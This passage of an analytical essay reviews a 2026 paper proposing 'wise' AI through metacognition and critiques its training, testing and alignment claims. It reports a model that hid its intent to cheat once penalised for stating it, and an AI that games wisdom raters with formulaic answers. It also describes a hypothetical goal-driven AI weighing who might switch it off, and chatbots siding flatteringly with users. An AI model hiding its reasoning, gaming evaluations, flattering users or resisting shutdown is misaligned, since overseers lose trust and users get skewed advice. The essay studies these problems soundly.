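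Alignment is the attempt to prevent this mismatch. The authors consider it extremely hard because people leave most of what they want unsaid. The paper clip company's shareholders would prefer fewer paper clips and more of everything else, but they wouldn't think to write that down. People fill such gaps with common sense, so the authors treat specifying a goal as a typical intractable problem that calls for wisdom.

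In the preprint, Johnson and colleagues also doubt that there is a right set of values to aim at. People disagree, for example about whether a chatbot should repeat a stereotype that is statistically accurate but socially harmful. Even if they agreed that AI should follow norms, norms differ between cultures, and the leading AI companies represent a narrow slice of one country. Even if every culture had the same norms, those norms might be wrong. People now find some past institutions abhorrent, so an AI that locked in today's values could stall moral progress.

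These are good reasons not to build one fixed list of values into a machine, but weaker reasons to give up on alignment, which the 2026 glossary defines as making AI pursue the goals its users intend. An AI that does what its user asks doesn't have to choose between happiness and liberty on behalf of every culture. But, as the authors noted in 2024, an AI perfectly aligned with a criminal or a hostile government is still dangerous.

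Johnson and colleagues retreated from their boldest conclusion. In 2024 they wrote that alignment "may not be a feasible or even desirable engineering goal", and presented wise AI as an alternative to it. In the final text, they propose engineering wise social interaction "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment", which they say may be necessary to achieve the goals of alignment. The new position is easier to defend because it no longer requires abandoning work on alignment, although "perhaps instead" leaves the old view open.

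### Aligning strategies instead of values

Their alternative is to align AI with good reasoning strategies rather than with the "right" values, and to embed it in institutions, such as governments and markets, that already channel people's conflicting interests productively. Values could then keep changing as people and machines adjust their general principles to fit their judgments about particular cases, and vice versa.

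Johnson and colleagues give one example of the first part, a bias toward inaction. If an action risks harm according to any one of several conflicting human norms, the AI doesn't carry it out. This object-level strategy needs metacognition to identify the conflicting norms and avoid overconfidence about them.

Checking with people before acting works well when a delay does little harm. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to clear out a shared folder, and some colleagues might still need the files. The agent holds off and asks them, which delays the job by a few hours.

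Suppose a hospital AI can order a blood transfusion for an unconscious patient. The doctors' norms require it, but the patient's family belongs to a religious community that considers transfusion a grave wrong, so the rule blocks the order. Yet withholding blood may kill the patient, which is a serious harm by the doctors' norms. If refusing counts as an action, the rule forbids both options. If it doesn't, the AI has sided with the family without weighing anything.

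More metacognition could even make this deadlock worse. Almost any action worth taking violates somebody's norms, so an AI that is better at seeking out perspectives will find more objections, and a less confident AI will take more of them seriously. Viewpoint balancing might break the deadlock, but only if the AI has some idea of which harms matter more and whose consent counts, which are the kind of questions about values that this approach was supposed to avoid.

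Leong makes a related objection. He grants that people may agree more about reasoning strategies than about values, but he expects enough disagreement about strategies to pose a challenge too. Grossmann's own 12-country survey, which found a general preference for self-reliance, somewhat supports this.

The part about institutions has a different weakness. Courts and markets restrain people largely because no single person can overpower them. The authors accept that a powerful AI could be hard to curtail, and institutions are unlikely to restrain a system that can outwit or outlast them. But ordinary tools such as liability, licensing and audits seem quite promising for the weaker systems that cause everyday failures.

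### From wise to good

Smarter machines might pursue bad goals, but the authors suggest that wiser ones perhaps would not, because people who reason wisely show more concern for the common good. Their evidence is *Wise deliberation sustains cooperation*, a 2017 study by Grossmann, Justin Brienza and Ramona Bobocel.

Johnson and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the link between wisdom and helping others holds above all for people who are trying to cooperate or settle a conflict. The final text leaves out this qualification. If it is correct, wise reasoning may help people act on a good motive rather than give them one.

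It is risky to extend findings about wise reasoning and human cooperation to AI. Nearly everyone in a study of human cooperation has a conscience of some kind, cares what others think and has to go on living among them. When such people consider another person's point of view, they have reasons to be moved by it. An AI might understand the same point of view perfectly and have no such reasons. Studies of people therefore can't show whether wise reasoning would have the same effect without human motives.

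Leong is sceptical for a more general reason. He accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and he sees no reason why wisdom should be an exception. He allows that training an AI to be wiser might also make it better aligned, without solving the whole problem. An early reader of the preprint objected that metacognition keeps an AI from doing what is wrong by its own standards, but that the paper leaves aside the problem of AIs with the wrong goals. An AI built to make paper clips, if it had excellent metacognition, would pursue that goal by recognising the limits of its forecasts, consulting experts on steel, and thinking hard about the viewpoint of anyone likely to switch it off.

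Johnson and colleagues could reply that such a machine isn't really wise, since it doesn't integrate other people's interests into its decisions. But if wisdom includes caring about those interests, then building a wise AI requires giving it good values, which is still the alignment problem.

Bengio has since taken a different approach, proposing a "Scientist AI" with other colleagues in 2025. It would explain what it observes and answer questions with explicit uncertainty, without pursuing goals in the world. It would have the humility of wise AI but avoid agency, whereas Johnson and colleagues expect AI to become a new type of agent within society.

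Johnson and colleagues answer such worries mainly by comparing wise AI with the status quo, which they describe as "advancing capabilities at a breakneck pace without wise metacognition". They concede that wise AI would add risks if the alternative were to halt all AI progress, but they think trying to make machines humble and good at balancing viewpoints is clearly better than the status quo. This is persuasive if developers are going to build powerful systems anyway. It is less persuasive if metacognition is itself a capability, because a system that catches its own mistakes pursues any goal more effectively, and adding metacognition could speed up the race that Johnson and colleagues dislike. They also say that AI will remain a collaborative tool in the medium term and won't act autonomously, which fits poorly with their own remark that AIs increasingly act as agents.

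Finally, they expect the four benefits to reinforce one another in a "virtuous cycle". A transparent system is easier for people to correct, which makes it more robust. Its partners are then more confident about cooperating with it, and cooperation helps it understand its users and explain itself better. Safety benefits from robustness and cooperation but doesn't strengthen the other three. The cycle would therefore work just as well for a system with a bad goal, making it more dependable, persuasive and trusted.

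## Training, building and testing wise AI

Johnson and colleagues first ask how people become wise, as a guide to building wise AI. They assume people learn object-level strategies mainly from experience and one another, because what works varies widely between situations. They suspect evolution built most metacognition into the human brain, because it is useful in every situation. They call this only a starting point and accept that culture and self-reflection also matter.

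Rules of thumb and metacognition may need different methods. Nobody could write down every wise rule of thumb, so Johnson and colleagues would let AI learn such rules from experience and from others. They doubt that experience alone would teach it metacognition.

Grossmann's own earlier work gives some reason to question this assumption. In his dissertation, *Getting Wisdom* (2012), he reports that older Americans reasoned more wisely about social conflicts than younger ones. The top fifth of scorers averaged 65 years old, and the rest averaged 45. Young Japanese adults did better than young Americans, and in two experiments people reasoned more wisely after he prompted them to view their own problems from a distance. He concludes that wisdom may be highly malleable.

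The skills he scored included recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and considering other people's perspectives, which the 2026 paper counts as metacognition. Evolution may still supply the basic capacity, as it does for language. But if experience and a simple prompt can improve how people use it, training may help machines more than the authors expect.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

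Developers usually train a model by minimizing a loss function, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The loss doesn't depend on how the model reached those outputs.

Suppose developers train an AI to copy Daphne, the cardiologist. It sees many cases in which she consulted a colleague, and it learns to recommend a consultation whenever the patient's file is long. This rule matches her decisions fairly well, but she consults colleagues because she notices gaps in her knowledge. The AI will fail when a short file describes something it doesn't understand. It's hard to see which strategy a model has learned, so human judges may keep rewarding the wrong one.

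Johnson and colleagues propose two ways around this. In one, developers first train the model only to identify which strategy a case calls for. Daphne should respond to her puzzling patient with intellectual humility, for example, but with a routine patient she might trust her usual judgment. Once the model can tell such cases apart, developers train it to carry out the strategy, for instance by stating what it doesn't know and asking someone who does.

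In the other approach, the model produces a strategy and an output together and is rewarded only if both are correct. A model that names humility as its strategy but then gives a confident diagnosis gets no reward, and neither does one that names the wrong strategy but happens to pick the right treatment.

Under either method, developers could compare what the model does with what a wise person would do, or ask whether people find its explanations acceptable. In 2024, Johnson and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring explanations to withstand "cross-examination" by wise humans.

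Rewarding the answer and the named strategy together is better than rewarding the answer alone, because a lucky guess is no longer enough to earn the reward. But the model also generates the strategy's name, so it could learn to write "humility" whenever a case resembles those where raters wanted it, while basing its decision on something else. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar problem in 2025. When they penalized a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating.

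Both methods also need someone to say which strategy is correct. Doctors may later find out whether the consultation helped Daphne's patient, but even wise people may disagree about what Willa should have done about her quarrelling children, so developers would be training the model on somebody's opinion.

### Can an LLM plan?

Johnson and colleagues also consider a more pessimistic view that wasn't in the 2024 preprint. Perhaps no amount of training will give current models human-level metacognition, just as a squirrel will never talk however much speech it hears. An LLM produces a word or part of a word, adds it to the text so far, and runs again on the longer text. Within each run, later layers send nothing back to earlier ones. The model predicts one step ahead and doesn't explicitly plan, though the authors grant that it can do some planning, such as preparing a rhyme in a poem.

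This is a fair description of how an LLM produces one word, but it understates what the model can do with words it has already written. Those words become part of its input, so a written plan can guide everything that follows, and the model can correct its written mistakes. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, rely on this by writing out their working before they answer, and they often switch approaches along the way.

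DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding only correct final answers and the right format, but the model also learned to go back over its own steps. Agents built on such models keep task lists, run tests and revise their plans when a test fails. So LLMs can plan explicitly, and training on outputs can encourage some metacognition.

It's less clear that this extends to perspectival metacognition. R1-Zero learned to check its work on problems whose answers a computer could mark, and there is no such signal for a family quarrel. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) raises a doubt that applies better to newer systems, arguing that an agent without persistent memory can't carry a record of its failures from one task to the next, so it never learns why its earlier reasoning went wrong. Developers can partly fix this without a new kind of network by storing the records and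 giving them back to the model.

### Six engineering ideas

The 2026 paper lists six ideas for building metacognition into AI, and the authors call them speculative. Most have a long history. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a program's own computations as actions to choose between. The program should keep thinking only while this is positive:

value of more thinking = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the time

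A chess program, for example, should stop examining moves once further analysis is unlikely to improve its choice enough to justify the time. This is metacognition, but it requires a common scale for weighing better decisions against lost time, which Willa doesn't have.

The first idea on the list is to add checkpoints where the system measures how uncertain its output is and how consistent it is with earlier outputs. If confidence falls below a threshold, the system pauses, then tries again or seeks outside verification. This depends on metacognitive sensitivity, since a model that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers will pause at the wrong times.

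Source tags would address "metacognitive myopia", the failure to consider where information came from. Developers would attach a reliability score to each source, and the system would lower the score when the source led it into error. Suppose a source has been right 8 times out of 10. If the score is the share of times the source has been right, three more errors reduce it from 80% to 8/13, or about 62%. Under this proposal, the system would also lower the score when a source leads to internal contradictions. This is risky, because the source may be right and the system wrong.

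A supervising layer would choose among strategies and audit the results. Cognitive architectures such as Soar, from the 1980s, had something like this, and several recent LLM systems do too. MIRROR has a "thinker" that writes an inner monologue and a "talker" that uses it to reply to the user. Pangu Embedded switches between a fast mode for routine problems and a slow mode for complex ones. EXAR has a module that assesses the model's outputs and uses the assessments to train the model further. Johnson and colleagues give no scores for these systems, and they note that such techniques remain imperfect and often have little to do with wisdom.

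Narrated reasoning means that the system writes out its reasoning so that users can check it. Reasoning models already do this, but Young's tests showed that they often leave out a hint that influenced their answers.

Cross-checking would require several AIs to agree, or to survive a debate with independently trained opponents, before the system gives an important answer. Johnson and colleagues cite Anthropic's Constitutional AI as an example, though in that method a model mostly critiques its own answers against written principles. Cross-checking is also a poor safeguard if the AIs share a fault. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which Myra Cheng and her team asked 11 LLMs for advice about personal conflicts, and all 11 took the user's side more often than people did. A panel of these models might unanimously side with the user.

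Offline replay would give the system time between tasks to revisit earlier problems, compare alternative lines of reasoning and update its calibration. Johnson and colleagues liken it to one possible function of the brain's activity at rest. Replay should help a tax program, which can find out which returns had errors. An AI that advises families seldom learns how things turned out, so it would have little besides its own opinions to check its reasoning against.

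### "Could you be wrong?"

A much easier method is to ask the model whether it might be mistaken. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, borrowed the question from research on human decisions, where asking people why they might be wrong often improves their judgment. He asked ChatGPT-4o the question after it gave answers with a known kind of flaw.

In one case, Hills asked the model to assign each word in a list to either Sara or John. It gave Sara "home" and "children" and gave John "salary" and "career". When he asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. In another case, the model answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ medical researchers had made up to test whether LLMs would admit ignorance. When Hills asked the same follow-up question, it said the disease appeared to be fictional. He then invented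 a disease of his own, and the model recognized that as fictional too.

He also asked about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily or feel less satisfied when they have more options. The model first described the effect as well established, although a large meta-analysis had found an average effect of virtually zero. It mentioned failed replications only after the follow-up.

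Hills ran each case more than ten times with consistent results, and got similar results with three other models. The model evidently had the information it needed to correct its answer, but didn't use it until prompted. This supports Hills's view that an LLM has to write something before it can evaluate it.

But he reports no accuracy scores. In all three of his examples, the model's first answer was flawed, and when asked whether it could be wrong, the model said yes. If it also says yes after a correct answer, the reply won't help a user tell good answers from bad ones, and the model may abandon answers that were right. A proper test would involve asking the question after both correct and incorrect answers and counting how often the model changed each.

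### Scoring a family quarrel

A test of wisdom has to assess the reasoning as well as the decision and describe each situation in enough detail for context to matter. Its problems must also be new, because models have probably been trained on the published ones. Johnson and colleagues propose starting with tasks that psychologists use on people. An AI would read a detailed dilemma and reflect on what should happen next, and raters would score its reflections against criteria set in advance. Other AI models could do the scoring if their scores matched those of human raters. Some dilemmas should concern the AI itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

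Johnson and colleagues take their model from Grossmann, Na and colleagues (2010), *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age*. Participants read about disputes and predicted how they would unfold. Some of the disputes came from real letters to an advice column, including one about siblings. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 3 (wisest) on six dimensions and averaged the scores, as Grossmann describes in his dissertation.

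Suppose that Willa's daughter borrowed money from her brother and hasn't paid it back. Here are two possible answers to the question of what will happen and what they should do:

- Answer A: "She owes him the money, so she should pay. He'll keep asking until she does, and that will be the end of it."
- Answer B: "He probably feels used, and she may think he's treating a favour like a bank loan. She could pay a little each month. That might calm things down, or they might resent each other for years. I don't know what they agreed at the start, and it matters."

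A rater might score them like this:

| Dimension | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the perspectives of those involved | 1 | 3 |
| Recognizes that things may change | 1 | 2 |
| Sees several ways the conflict could unfold | 1 | 3 |
| Recognizes uncertainty and limits of knowledge | 1 | 3 |
| Looks for a resolution | 2 | 2 |
| Looks for a compromise | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 2.7 |

B does seem wiser. Grossmann also checked the scoring with 141 wisdom researchers and professionals, who judged high-scoring answers wiser than low-scoring ones for five of the six stories. The exception was a story about a quarrel between spouses.

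The scheme would still need changes before it could test the 2026 theory. It always rewards compromise, but Willa is supposed to reconsider compromise if one child is exploiting the other. If the daughter had tricked her brother out of the money, B would keep its high score for compromise even though A might be the better advice. None of the six dimensions covers deference to experts, which the authors consider part of wisdom. Longer answers also tended to score higher. This didn't explain older people's higher scores, but it could inflate chatbots' scores, since they tend to write at length.

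Answer B is also easy to produce by formula: mention both sides, predict two outcomes, suggest a compromise and admit to not knowing something. Leong worries that AI will learn to do this, displaying metacognition that is shallow but good enough to satisfy the raters. This is more likely if developers train models on the same criteria they use to test them. A model can still apply the formula to new dilemmas, even though it can't have memorized the answers. A better test would include pairs of cases that look alike but call for different responses, such as one where compromise is fair and another where it rewards someone who cheated.

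Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues agree that no advance test can be complete. They call benchmarks a crucial start, but say there is "no substitute for interacting with the real world", so society should integrate AI slowly. Slow integration is sensible, but it only works as a test if someone follows up on the results. Willa may not know for ten years whether her advice was good, and companies that compete to release models are unlikely to wait that long.

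### What LLMs have scored so far

Johnson and colleagues propose a test in which LLMs answer new dilemmas and raters score the answers on Grossmann's dimensions. Nobody seems to have published such a test yet. The nearest results come from other kinds of test, and the models do well on them.

*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) describes a questionnaire that scores nine families of LLMs on five virtues. The families averaged 90.4 out of 100 for practical wisdom, their highest average of the five. GPT models averaged 92.3 and Llama models 87.4. Because the scores are so close to the maximum, the questionnaire is little help in telling which models are wiser, and a high score may only mean that a model can identify the answer that sounds virtuous.

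*NICE* (2026) is a benchmark for social intelligence that compares rankings by LLMs and by people with rankings by experts. The LLMs agreed with the experts slightly more than people did, with average scores of 0.751 and 0.704, but people did better by 9 points on one of the eleven dimensions.

The advice study that Stanford University describes is closer to everyday use, and its results are much worse. Cheng's team based 2,000 of the prompts on Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to the consensus of other users. Across these prompts and general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than humans did. This is poor viewpoint balancing, because it gives less weight to the view of the person missing from the conversation.

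These studies used different tasks, so they can't prove that the same model recognizes wise answers and then fails to give them. That is still plausible, because companies train chatbots partly on what users like. If so, the problem may be less that the models can't see the other side than that their training doesn't reward mentioning it. The Stanford result is better evidence for the paper's "weak link" than most of what the paper cites, but it doesn't show that missing metacognition is the cause.

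### Advisers or agents

The universities promoted the paper in strong terms. The University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* (2026) calls it the first research to suggest realistic ways to integrate wisdom into AI, and Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* makes almost the same claim. Both call it a study, though it is an opinion article that tests none of its proposals. The claim to be first is also generous, because Brett Karlan and Colin Allen had already published *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, which the paper cites, and work on metareasoning is decades older.

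The preprint also prompted a small online discussion. One reader agreed that LLMs don't check their own thinking by default and expected such checks to make agents much more capable. Another suspected that evaluators overestimate people, who are often badly calibrated themselves. Leong hoped the paper would become a landmark and help artificial wisdom grow into a field of its own.

Leong mainly disagrees with Johnson and colleagues about what to build. They mostly imagine wise AI acting in the world, whereas he wants wise AI that advises people. Humans could then make up for the AI's weaknesses, which adds a layer of safety and makes the systems useful sooner. If people later decided they needed autonomous agents, the advisers could help build them. Grossmann replied that he liked the idea and that nothing in the paper counts against it, since everything depends on how people use the technology.

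The final text is closer to Leong's position than the preprint was. It adds a remark about AI remaining a collaborative tool, "supporting rather than replacing human wisdom". Johnson and colleagues also ask whether people who leave their metacognition to machines might become less wise.

Early experiments suggest that an AI adviser can have the opposite effect. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, found in a randomized experiment with 400 people that a structured conversation with an LLM could make them more intellectually humble. Wen and Ma (2026), in *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, got a more mixed result with 111 Chinese university students. AI guidance clarified the students' values and strengthened their sense of agency, but the improvement in their wise reasoning came from prompts in a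 questionnaire.

Both experiments used AI that researchers had set up to encourage reflection. Leong's argument is harder to defend for an ordinary chatbot that takes the user's side, because he relies on people to catch the adviser's mistakes. Someone in the middle of a quarrel would find it hard to notice that the advice favors them too much.
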